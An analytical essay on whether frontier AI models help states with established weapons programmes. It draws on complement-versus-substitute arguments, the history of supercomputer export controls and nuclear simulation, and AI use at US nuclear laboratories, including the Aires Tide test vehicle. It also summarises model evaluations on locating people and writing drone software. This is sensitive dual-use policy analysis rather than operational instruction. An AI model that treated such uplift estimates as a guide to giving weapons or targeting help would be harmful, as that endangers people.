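# The strategic value of frontier AI models to states with established weapons programmes

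## The question, and how to judge what a model adds

The strategic value of a frontier AI model to a state with an established weapons programme is the change it makes in what that state can compel, deter or survive in a contest with another state. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A single such model can write software, digest documents, work through mathematics and answer technical questions. An established programme already has weapons-development capacity, meaning the people, laboratories, test data, test ranges, materials and factories a state uses to design and make weapons. The United States, Russia, China and several smaller states have this capacity.

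There is disagreement about whether a state's existing capacity makes a model more or less valuable to it. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, raises both possibilities. It covers how well various models locate people and write software for simulated drones. Anthropic thinks the results matter mostly for poorly resourced groups, which would gain expertise they never had, but also for states that cannot employ enough analysts or engineers. The company did not directly measure uplift, the increase in what an actor can do with a model compared with without it, so the results do not show which of the two gains more.

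### Complement or substitute

Economists call an input a complement if it becomes more valuable as one has more of another input. A substitute replaces the other input, so it is most valuable to those who lack that input. The dispute is about whether a frontier model is a complement or a substitute.

Suppose a frontier model complements weapons-development capacity. A model produces text, such as a design, a program or a calculation. Someone must then check it, build what it describes, test the result and manufacture it in quantity. A state with weapons laboratories can do all of this, while a group without them can do little with the same text, so the best-equipped states should gain most. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) makes the strongest version of this argument. The paper, written from Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons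 laboratories, focuses on problems that need advanced expertise in several fields but whose solutions are easy to check. In its worked example, codebreaking, half a dozen mathematicians at 20,000 dollars a month each might produce one promising idea in a very good year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents, which are models set to carry out tasks on their own, could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

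At a few hundred dollars per thousand attempts, each attempt by a model costs about 30 cents, so it is worth making even if it has only one three-millionth of the human team's chance of success. But the prices are illustrative, and the calculation holds only if each attempt has some chance of success and the attempts differ from one another. Generous and colleagues admit that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer would find. The cost of checking answers also matters. A computer can check a codebreaking algorithm, but testing a new material or engine requires a laboratory or a test stand. A state that already has these facilities and decades of test data can check more kinds of answer cheaply, which is perhaps the best reason to think that existing capacity makes a model more valuable.

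Suppose instead that a model is a substitute for expertise. An established state already has expertise, in people with long experience and in secret records that no public model was trained on, so an extra engineer adds less there than in a small group. Such a state is slowed down by materials, testing and production, and a model supplies none of these. On this view the best-equipped states gain least. The Los Alamos paper offers some support for this view too. Generous and colleagues think that AI is reducing the talent, materials and time that a small group needs to create a serious threat, though in November 2025 they saw no sign that such groups could yet endanger a nation's survival. They also suggest that advantage may come to depend less on scarce trained people and more on computing power. If so, a state's existing engineers would give it less of an advantage, and a rich newcomer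 with enough chips could narrow the gap.

The two claims are less opposed than they look. A model can save an engineer's time and also make a test range more valuable, because there are then more designs to test. "Gains most" can also refer to either proportional or total gain. A group that had no guidance engineer and now has a passable one has made a very large proportional gain but may still threaten nobody, while a gain of a few per cent across a national programme could be much larger in total. The answer therefore depends on which input is scarce in a particular programme.

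A model's marginal value is what it adds beyond what the state could do with its own experts, its own tools and the next-best model it can get. In Anthropic's tests, this varied a good deal by task. Claude Mythos Preview located photographs with a median error of 37 km, against 385 km for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters are published, so that anyone can run it on their own computers). Champion players of an online geography game were out by 151 km on a similar but not identical task. When the models had to work out where people lived from a week of their posts, Mythos Preview's error was 20.1 km and Kimi K3's was 26.4 km. A state that had to use Kimi K3 would therefore lose very little accuracy in locating people from their posts, though it would lose a lot in locating photographs.

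### How much of a programme a model can speed up

The work of a weapons programme falls roughly into five kinds. Research establishes what is possible. Design turns this into a specification, and testing shows whether the design works. Production covers the materials and the factory as well as the weapon. Fielding puts the weapon into the hands of trained crews and keeps it in repair. On a computer, a model can search the literature, do calculations, write simulation and control software, draft designs, plan tests, analyse their results and write much of the manufacturing paperwork, but it cannot machine a part, fly a missile or train a crew.

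Making the nuclear material has typically taken far more money and staff than designing the weapon, according to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), a sociologist's collection of essays on technology. In the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, the workforce that built the reactors at Hanford reached 45,000, while the design laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Physical work remains slow even in programmes that have had their factories for decades. Generous and colleagues report that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to an existing warhead typically take ten years.

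A simple formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, shows what follows for speed. Let s be the share of programme time that the model speeds up, and k the factor by which it speeds up that share. The rest of the programme, 1 - s, takes as long as before, and the affected part now takes s/k. Hence

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 - s) + s/k)

If a model makes 30 per cent of the work in a ten-year programme ten times faster (s = 0.3), the programme takes 10 × (0.7 + 0.03), or 7.3 years. If it makes 80 per cent of the work ten times faster (s = 0.8), the programme takes 10 × (0.2 + 0.08), or 2.8 years.

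The untouched share, or bottleneck, sets a minimum duration that no increase in k can reduce. Generous and colleagues cite an AI weather model whose developers report a speed-up of 45,000 over traditional simulation, and they treat weather as representative of the physics simulations behind modern weapons. In the first example, raising k from 10 to 45,000 saves less than four months, and the programme still takes 7.0 years. Most of the disagreement over the value of models is therefore, in effect, about s.

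Here the two claims again support opposite conclusions. A state that already has its factories and full stores of material does not have to wait for them, so more of its remaining work is done at a desk and s is high. A newcomer that must first build a plant has a low s, however good its model. That favours the established state. But an established state may already design quickly and spend its years in testing, certification and production, in which case its s is low too. We cannot tell from the length of a programme which is the case. The decade that a warhead modification takes includes calculation, testing and factory work, and Generous and colleagues do not say in what proportions.

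The formula also measures only the time to finish a fixed piece of work, so it misses a better design that arrives no sooner. Nor does it count parallel projects, where the same staff develop four designs instead of one (though all four may then have to wait for the same test range). The largest omission is probably work that nobody attempted for lack of staff. Anthropic observes that many people and facilities are protected from foreign intelligence services less by secrecy than by the time analysts would need to assess them. In one of its tests, a typical file ran to about 37,000 words, which would take a person some two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview delivered a full assessment in about 11 minutes. The files were synthetic, and a fast assessment may not be accurate. Still, if a service uses a model to assess files it would never otherwise have opened, the formula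 can't measure the gain, because there is no earlier duration to divide.

### Tacit knowledge

The best-known reason to doubt that a model could simply supply expertise comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words, equations or diagrams, and so can copy and send. Tacit knowledge is skill learned by practice and passed on in person, which documents do not fully convey. The stock example is riding a bicycle. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the study, adds that someone with wide book knowledge of science who attempts a delicate experiment from written instructions alone will fail at first and learn slowly, if at all. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons design depends on tacit skill, so if all the designers died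 without successors, a later generation would in a sense have to reinvent the weapon, even with the documents in front of it.

One of their three kinds of evidence is the Manhattan Project. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future scientific director, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Within about three years Los Alamos had grown to a technical staff of 3,000, and much of the unforeseen work was practical engineering.

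MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, who told them that computer programs of up to a million lines did not remove the need for judgement. Designers thought a prediction pretty good if the measured explosive yield came within 25 per cent of it. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design and found that he could not. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and one interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

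The last body of evidence is the spread of the bomb to other states. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description and detailed diagram of the American bomb in 1945, but the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain took five years, even though it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies, but it was still short of skilled people when war stopped its programme in 1991.

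This evidence is not conclusive, as the two sociologists acknowledge. The Soviet Union and Britain also had to produce their own nuclear material, so the years they took reflect more than the difficulty of design. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress judgement, though colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is the closest to a controlled case. It had the national stock of material and access to the Los Alamos documents, yet its first two tests failed. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so even this case does not isolate the effect of missing skill.

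The argument weakens the substitute claim, that a model can give a newcomer the expertise of an established laboratory, because a model learns largely from what people have written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention in passing that tacit knowledge is a major barrier to building human knowledge into intelligent machines. The argument supports the complement claim to the extent that experienced people can spot and repair a model's mistakes. But it also raises a problem for both claims. If a superpower had only about fifty good designers, then expertise was scarce even in one of the best-equipped programmes in the world, contrary to what the substitute claim assumes. The scarce part was judgement, which is what a model is least likely to supply.

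The main reply is that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a programme but does not stop it, and that such knowledge does not always stay tacit. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013), concludes that a programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. He also describes how equipment can replace some of this skill. The polymerase chain reaction, a standard method of copying DNA, at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept much of this. They agree that later programmes benefit from knowing that the task is possible, that people can learn some of the relevant skills in the civil nuclear industry, and that a crude weapon might require less skill than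 the sophisticated ones their interviewees had designed.

A frontier model could be another such machine. In Anthropic's drone tests, models wrote flight software, read the record of each simulated flight, corrected their code and flew again, so they were learning by trial fairly literally. But the trials were only simulated, and Anthropic says that nothing substitutes for hardware testing when engineering has to work on a battlefield. The reply is therefore strong for software and much weaker for work with metals and explosives.

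### Usefulness, advantage and the four questions

A model is militarily useful if it improves the speed, cost or quality of some military task. It has strategic value if it changes what one state can compel, deter or survive in a contest with another. Military usefulness does not guarantee strategic value, since a state may process its intelligence files in a tenth of the time and still win no further concessions from its rival. A rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons also limits what even a much better-armed state can force on it. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they note that a state with such a breakthrough would keep it secret.

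A state's gain from AI also has to be compared with what a rival gains from its own models. In the ten-year example, a rival with an equal programme might have a model that speeds up the same work fivefold rather than tenfold. With s = 0.3, the rival finishes in 7.6 years and the first state in 7.3. Each saves more than two years, a large absolute gain that would matter a great deal against a third state without AI, but the better model gives a lead of under four months. With s = 0.8, the times are 3.6 and 2.8 years, a lead of nearly ten months.

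By this calculation, a lead of several months in AI capability is unlikely to give one side a massive strategic advantage in anything that must pass through a long programme of testing and production. Generous and colleagues fear that such a lead could, and their fear is better founded where an attacker needs no such programme. For instance, a model might find a weakness in an existing defence that the defender would need ten years to repair.

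Whether a model has strategic value in a given case then comes down to four questions.

1. What was the bottleneck? The bottleneck is the step that limits how fast or how far a programme can go. If it was the number of trained people or the hours they had, a model can matter a great deal. If it was material, access to a test range or factory space, faster work elsewhere mostly ends in a queue.

2. What would the state have used instead? The alternative may be its own experts, the specialised software its laboratories already run, or an open-weight model that costs nothing to obtain. Only the difference counts as the model's contribution.

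3. Did the output leave the computer? An untested design is evidence of what a model can write, and it is weak evidence of a weapon. For hardware, somebody has to have built the thing and tried it. For hacking, the equivalent is a program that worked against a real network.

4. Did it change what the state could do to a rival? The rival has to be taken as it is, with its own models, its own countermeasures and, in some cases, its own nuclear weapons.

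## Supercomputers and nuclear weapons design: an earlier version of the dispute

From the 1980s to the 2000s, American officials, legislators and computer makers argued over whether selling fast computers to nuclear-armed states would help them improve their weapons. Supercomputers, like frontier models, have many civilian uses and can help with weapons work without being weapons. The dispute is therefore useful evidence on whether such a technology helps an established weapons programme more than a new one.

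In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee that coordinated restrictions on exports to the Eastern bloc. Until the mid-1980s, almost any computer sold to a communist country needed American approval. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, agreed to control their export jointly. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, attributes the early success of this system to the fact that the machines were large, few in number and needed long support from the manufacturer, so a state could hardly acquire and run one in secret.

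By about 1990 ordinary workstations were catching up with older supercomputers, and the consensus broke down. Johnston describes two camps in Washington, one concerned with trade and the other with the spread of nuclear weapons. Senator John Glenn, a leading member of the second camp, warned in 1989 that a state could acquire a nuclear arsenal without exploding a device. He feared that states such as Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea would use fast computers to design and test weapons by simulation. This was a version of the substitute claim, in which the computer replaces the test site that a newcomer lacks. Computer makers complained that the limits were out of date and that foreign competitors were taking their sales.

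### What a computer does in warhead design

A weapons code is a program that calculates, step by step, what happens to the materials in a warhead as it explodes. Designers can change the design and run the program again, which costs far less than another nuclear test. Like weather models, these programs divide space into cells and time into short steps. Halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions produces eight times as many cells, and the time steps usually have to be halved too, which makes 16 times as much to calculate. A computer 1,000 times as fast therefore improves the resolution by a factor of only about 5.6 (the fourth root of 1,000).

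A more detailed simulation helps little if the program contains a wrong assumption about how a material behaves. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart report in *Building on the Basics* (1995) that no computer of the time could run a weapons code from fundamental physics alone. American designers based their models partly on data from nuclear tests, and refined them as more data came in. Designers usually check a code by having it reproduce a past test. If the result is close, they have some reason to trust the code for similar warheads, but less reason the further a new design departs from anything tested. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed accepted that predictions might be rough even after a close match.

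Early nuclear weapons needed little computing. Goodman and colleagues say that designing a nuclear weapon never took enormous computing power, though many people believed it did. The designers of the first bombs had only mechanical calculators. In the winter of 1945–46, Los Alamos physicists ran an early hydrogen-bomb calculation on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, which could do about 5,000 additions a second. The machines available in 1952, when the United States first tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb, were not much faster.

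The table compares ENIAC with two later machines and with American export limits. The limits come from Goodman and colleagues and from *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The official unit from 1991 was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The figures for the three machines use slightly different measures, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

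| Machine or limit | Year | Millions of operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1945 | 0.005 |
| Cray-1, an early supercomputer | 1976 | 160 |
| Official definition of a supercomputer | 1991 | 195 |
| Official definition of a supercomputer, as revised | 1994 | 1,500 |
| Fastest computer a civilian buyer in Russia or China could import without a licence | 1996 | 7,000 |
| ASCI Red, at the American weapons laboratory Sandia | 1997 | over 1,000,000 |

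A computer at the 1996 limit was more than a million times as fast as ENIAC, so computing power did not constrain a state that wanted only what the United States had in 1952.

### The end of American testing

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Congress imposed a moratorium that autumn, President Clinton extended it, and in 1996 the United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which it has never ratified. Before the moratorium, a laboratory with doubts about a warhead could test one by exploding it. Since then the laboratories have had to judge ageing warheads from inspections, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, old test records and simulation. This work is officially called stockpile stewardship, and in 1993 Congress told the Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, to set up a programme for it. According to Johnston,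 the department's Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, from which ASCI Red took its name, was responsible for testing by simulation.

The end of testing made additional simulation more valuable even before computers improved, because the government had given up the main alternative. Simulation could replace new tests, but it still depended on data from old ones. The United States had records from more than 1,000 tests, while the Soviet Union had conducted about 700 and China 45.

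In 1995 Goodman and colleagues expected that confidence in existing weapons would be hard to maintain without testing, but that extensive simulation on the most powerful computers available could limit the loss of confidence. They added that other countries might choose simpler safety measures that needed much less computing. The huge American demand for computers after 1992 is therefore weak evidence of what another nuclear state would need.

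### Which states stood to gain

The Commerce and Defense departments sponsored *Building on the Basics*, which became much of the basis for the looser controls that Clinton announced in October 1995. Goodman and colleagues argue that export controls make sense only if three premises hold: some important military problems require a fast computer, some hostile states have the scientists and armed forces to work on such problems, and the computers have features that make it possible to control them. The second premise builds the complement claim into the policy, since there is no point in denying a computer to a state that could not use the results.

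For nuclear weapons, Goodman and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Glenn's. They thought controls on computers would make no fundamental difference to whether new states acquired the bomb, because a personal computer was enough for a basic design. But controls would slow the improvement of weapons in states that already had them and reduce those states' confidence in their stockpiles. More advanced weapons required both a computer of at least 1,500 MTOPS and nuclear test data. They considered the data more important, because no computer then available was likely to be sufficient without it.

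Their evidence on computing requirements was thinner than these conclusions suggest. They had about three months and reviewed some 700 American defence applications, mostly through a database of what the users had or wanted. They needed to know the slowest machine that would do each job, but found that people rarely think about this, because today's computer always seems barely adequate to a scientist or engineer. When they did get an answer, it could be very low. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior computing staff estimated that a machine of 0.8 MTOPS would just have been enough. A state trying to copy the aircraft would have had more trouble with the advanced composite materials than with the computing. The later F-22 fighter required a much harder calculation, and its designers used a Cray of 958 MTOPS. The old mainframe could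 probably have done the work, but the Cray was more economical.

In a study finished in June 1998, the Energy Department compared what different countries' nuclear weapons programmes would gain from faster computers. According to GAO, the department concluded that the gain depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the state had good and relevant test data. China's programme stood to gain the most, particularly under a complete ban on testing. Russia's would gain less because of its long testing experience, although faster computers could increase its confidence in its stockpile. A new nuclear state would probably manage only simple weapons, for which personal computers were adequate.

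India and Pakistan come closest to a natural experiment. Both had tested nuclear devices in May 1998, a month before the study was complete, and the Energy Department thought the new data might let them make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The computers had not changed, so any extra value would come from the data, as one would expect if computers and test data are complements.

These findings support, with a qualification, the view that faster computers most helped states that already had test data and codes. A state needed some data before a fast computer was worth much to it, but the state with the most data outside the West was not the one that stood to gain most. China was in between. It had enough tests to check a code against but too few to answer most questions from its records, and it would soon be unable to carry out more. These findings were expert judgements about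 potential gains, and nobody had measured an improvement in a foreign warhead.

Other parts of the government disagreed about the military value of computers in general. The Commerce Department told GAO that computing power was a secondary consideration for many military purposes, and that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. The Defense Department listed high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare and credited it with making American weapon systems cheaper to deploy and more effective. Both could be right if fast computers complement laboratories, test ranges and factories. GAO was unimpressed with the evidence on either side. When asked for its research, Commerce cited only the 1995 Goodman study. Except for nuclear weapons, the executive branch had not worked out how particular countries would use fast computers, or how fast the computers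 would have to be.

The 1996 rules left exporters to decide for themselves whether a buyer was military. In 1997 it emerged that several fast computers had gone without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China, according to LegiStorm's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, a summary of a later GAO report. A statement at a U.S. Senate hearing put the number in the Russian laboratories at five, citing Russia's minister of atomic energy, Victor Mikhailov. Congress responded by requiring companies to notify the Commerce Department before such sales. The Energy Department later judged that Russia's weapons programme would gain less from such machines than China's would.

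In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Patrick Homer concluded that controls on hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. There were many military applications, but it was increasingly difficult to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile state was likely to pursue effectively, and that controls could severely delay. Buyers could now get high performance by linking cheap processors together. The Commerce Department's announcement, reproduced in Young's mailing-list post *HPC Report* (1998), confirmed the earlier study's forecast that computers of over 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. About a year later, the department's export office, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, expected companies to be selling single chips of that speed by early 2000. In 2006 the government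 replaced the MTOPS measure with a new formula.

### The Chinese weapons institute

The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops and maintains China's nuclear weapons, has been on an American export blacklist since 1997. *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, *Wall Street Journal*, 2023) reported from procurement documents that the academy had nevertheless bought advanced American chips at least a dozen times since 2020. They included Intel's Xeon Gold processors and Nvidia's GeForce RTX graphics cards, according to TechSpot's *Chinese nuclear weapons institute uses Intel, Nvidia hardware despite US tech ban*. Resellers and online marketplaces such as Taobao had the chips for sale, so the academy did not need an elaborate smuggling operation to get them.

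There is some evidence of what the chips were for. Many went to the academy's laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions, according to Straight Arrow News' account of the newspaper's investigation. The newspaper also found at least 34 research papers from the academy over the previous decade that mentioned American semiconductors. Nuclear experts identified at least seven of these as related to maintaining the nuclear stockpile, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*.

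This fits what the Energy Department expected in 1998. China has not tested since 1996, and its weapons scientists have used American hardware for the kind of simulation that becomes more valuable when testing ends. But a paper that mentions a processor does not show that a warhead became lighter or more reliable. The purchases are also weak evidence of how much the American hardware helped, because China had alternatives. In 1998 GAO judged that China's home-built supercomputers were few, inferior to American ones and based on American technology, but by 2016 the fastest computer on the international ranking was a Chinese machine with Chinese processors. The academy may have bought American chips because they were cheaper or easier to program, and might have done much the same work without them. The blacklist probably made its work somewhat more expensive and less convenient, but there is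 no good public evidence of how much it delayed the weapons work, if at all.

### From computers to models

Test data is about as important for AI as it was for computers, and may be more so, because somebody still has to check a model's proposals. A code with a wrong assumption repeats the same error every time, and its programmers can look for the faulty equation, whereas a model's mistakes may differ each time and are often hard to trace.

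As with supercomputers under the test ban, the value of a frontier model depends on which other methods a state can still use, and this may change for political reasons unrelated to the model. The F-117A's designers used a computer more than 200 times as fast as the one they needed. Similarly, a laboratory's use of a frontier model, as at Los Alamos now, does not show that an older or cheaper model would have failed.

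The largest difference is that a frontier model gives whoever obtains it some of the expertise as well. It can explain a method, write a program and suggest what to calculate next. A supercomputer calculates what experts specify, so whoever bought a Cray still had to supply the physicists, the code and the data. Goodman and colleagues therefore described the experience of American practitioners as a strategic asset that other countries could not easily duplicate, and recommended that the United States cultivate it whatever happened to hardware controls.

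The reassuring finding that faster computers added little for a newcomer is therefore the one that applies least well to AI models. Computing was not the newcomer's bottleneck. If the bottleneck was a shortage of trained people, a model could help where a supercomputer could not. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI may soon substitute for the skilled personnel a bomb programme has traditionally required, and that in the worst case frontier systems could rival whole design teams within a few years. They expect established nuclear states to benefit as well, perhaps through new kinds of warhead.

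Their article supports these claims with other people's research on AI progress and a formal model of a race between concealment and detection. They chose the formal model's starting values themselves (20 for concealment and 50 for detection) and present it as an aid to thinking, not a prediction, so it does not show how much expertise an AI model can replace. They also suggest that simulation can increasingly replace full-scale tests, which would help a newcomer avoid detection. The studies of the 1990s give a reason to doubt this, at least for advanced weapons, because a state that has never tested has no test results of its own to check a simulation against.

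Allison and Herzog answer the objection to their view that weak institutions have often struggled to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. They reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who know how to use it. This is a fair point about operating a model, and far fewer states had people who could operate a Cray in 1985. But it does not extend to judging whether a warhead calculation is right, which few people outside a weapons laboratory have had any chance to practise.

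## AI models in the American nuclear weapons laboratories

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories, all part of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads and makes new ones. Los Alamos and Livermore design the parts of a warhead that explode, and Sandia engineers most of the rest. The laboratories hold the country's nuclear test records and run some of the fastest computers in the world, so if existing capacity makes a frontier model more valuable, they should gain more than almost anyone. They have used such models heavily since 2025, but their main published quantitative result concerns a test vehicle, and there is no public evidence yet that the models have led to a better warhead.

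### What the laboratories installed

On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement with OpenAI to install an OpenAI reasoning model on its Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia. Staff at the national laboratories already used OpenAI's models for hundreds of purposes, and the agreement would let them use the models with secret data. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) described the nuclear part of the work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review selected uses.

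That May, OpenAI staff arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards, carrying the parameters of a model called o3 in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had by then moved to the classified network. Venado has no internet connection, and scientists at the three laboratories type their questions from desktop computers, as they would with any chatbot. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised how fast people came to depend on the model.

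It is less clear which models the laboratories have used since then. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, refers only to "a frontier commercial AI model" in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), his account of a project that year. He adds that an industry team spent the better part of a year at Los Alamos loading its model onto Venado. If each new model takes that long, the laboratories will often be working with an older one than the public has. NNSA has also authorised its first cloud service for secret nuclear weapons data, which it runs with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Williams told an Amazon conference that the government could no longer take five to seven years to buy something and expect to keep up with industry.

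The laboratories are also building their own model. Each has secret data that it cannot easily share with the other two, so each trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends out only the resulting parameters. Software averages the three sets of parameters into one model and returns it to the laboratories for the next round of training. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia, who leads the project, said in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial language models "often fall short" on questions relevant to NNSA's work because they have not been trained on the specialised data. This is good evidence that models and existing capacity are complements, because the best-equipped user found the commercial product inadequate for some of its questions and owns the data that might fix this. So far the project has produced only a prototype.

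Since November 2025 much of this work has come under the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and equip them with AI. Vox reported an initial budget of 320 million dollars. In July 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) described a 5-billion-dollar programme. Los Alamos and Sandia were then chosen to lead 13 projects, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. The weapons side is less public. Williams, who calls it "the dark side" of the mission, writes that it will improve warhead designs, discover new strategic materials and speed up production. He also wants weapons beyond those already planned. This goes well beyond the work OpenAI described in January 2025, although Williams does not say whose model will be used.

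In July 2026 the NNSA announced plans for two new computers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, and expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026). Mission will do only classified work.

### Named tasks and missing measurements

In August 2025, Los Alamos named one weapons task, research on how plutonium ages. Radioactive decay damages plutonium's crystal structure and leaves small amounts of helium inside it. The laboratories need to know when this will affect how a warhead's core behaves, but they cannot detonate a warhead to find out. An AI model can search decades of reports, write programs to analyse measurements and suggest which experiment to do next, but the measurements themselves have to come from samples of old plutonium.

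NNSA's acting head at the time listed less exotic uses, such as analysing diagnostic data, planning experiments and improving how facilities run. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, suggested to Vox that AI might help find a high explosive that is harder to set off by accident or less toxic to the people handling it, or warhead components that are cheaper to make. These were hopes, and if realised they would mostly make the existing arsenal safer and cheaper. Grider was looking forward to writing less software.

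Work done with older tools is easily credited to the new models. When Grider told Vox that his staff can give a weapon a chosen defect "and then blow it up 1000 different ways", he was describing simulation, which the laboratories were using long before they had a chatbot. They also already had specialised machine learning. In 2019, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set up its Vidya project to combine several efforts to apply machine learning to weapons design and stockpile decisions. Another Livermore model predicted, days in advance, that a fusion experiment in 2022 would achieve ignition, and its developers later published the result in *Science*. This is better evidence than anything the laboratories have released about o3, because the prediction could be checked against what happened. But the model was built for the purpose, so it is an example of the specialised tools against which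 a frontier model should be measured.

Language models may help by making such tools easier to use. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*, a team from all three laboratories designs targets for fusion experiments using a Livermore system called the Multi-Agent Design Assistant, which turns a request in ordinary English into the input files for a physics simulation. This could save designers a lot of time if preparing simulations takes up much of their week, but it doesn't make the simulations more accurate.

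The laboratories have announced which of them share the model on Venado for weapons work and what they hope to do with it, but they have not published how much time it saves or how often it is wrong. Outsiders also do not know which questions weapons designers ask it, whether anyone has compared their work with and without it, or whether a warhead component has changed as a result. Secrecy is an obvious reason, so the lack of published results is only weak evidence that the gains are small. The successes that do become public also call for caution, because NNSA chooses which ones to announce.

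### Aires Tide

The most concrete of these successes is Aires Tide, which NNSA (2026) announced in June 2026 as the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission. It is an 11-foot-long, cone-shaped flight test vehicle whose instruments record the heat and vibration a warhead would undergo on the way to its target. It is not a weapon and contains no nuclear material.

In Williams's account, engineers at the laboratories entered the requirements for the vehicle and its instruments and received thousands of initial designs. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Livermore, simulated the designs to narrow the field. The engineers and the model then refined the remaining designs over many rounds, and people made the final choice. A large metal 3D printer made the body in seven nested pieces in less than six days.

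NNSA says that the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than one made by traditional methods. Figures from the laboratory that tested it imply a smaller gain in speed. Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026) reports that researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in the five months from October 2025 to March 2026, and that the same process would normally take about two years. That is a little under five times faster. The drop tests that NNSA cites came later, in May. If the usual two years include a flight test, the comparable period for this vehicle is about seven and a half months, which makes its development roughly three times faster.

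The cost figure is also hard to interpret. Williams puts an ordinary test vehicle at $1 million to $2 million, so a fifteenth of that would be about $70,000 to $130,000, but he claims "perhaps a tenfold reduction" in the cost of each flight test. NNSA's announcement gave no breakdown, so we do not know whether either figure includes the engineers' time or the use of two of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

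Even if the figures are right, they measure the combined effect of the model, the printer and a project with unusually light requirements. Sandia says Aires Tide was a concept demonstrator, never meant for production. In its May test, a half-scale version was dropped from a balloon, and NNSA says the May drops were from 32,000 feet. A warhead from an intercontinental missile enters the atmosphere at around twenty times the speed of sound, so engineers can learn fairly little about the hottest part of the flight from a drop at that height. Isolating the model's contribution would require a comparison with a second team that had the same printer, computers and requirements but no frontier model, and nobody has reported one.

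Although Williams heads the best-equipped weapons programme, he explains the gain by arguing that AI and 3D printing get round two old constraints on advanced weapons, scarce engineering talent and expensive production. His example is the Tallboy, a British bomb of the Second World War that depended on the genius of one engineer, Barnes Wallis. Similarly, one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees in the 1980s counted only about fifty good American warhead designers. But the model was useful at Los Alamos partly because El Capitan could test thousands of its suggestions, and few other states could run that many tests. The model therefore seems to have reduced the need for engineers while making supercomputers more valuable.

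Aires Tide could ease a bottleneck in flight testing. The laboratories have to fit their flight tests into the armed forces' crowded schedules, and a cheap vehicle of their own would let them fly more often. If that works, AI will have shortened some of the testing as well as the design, and models will be able to speed up more of a weapons programme than its desk work.

### Plutonium cores and a current warhead

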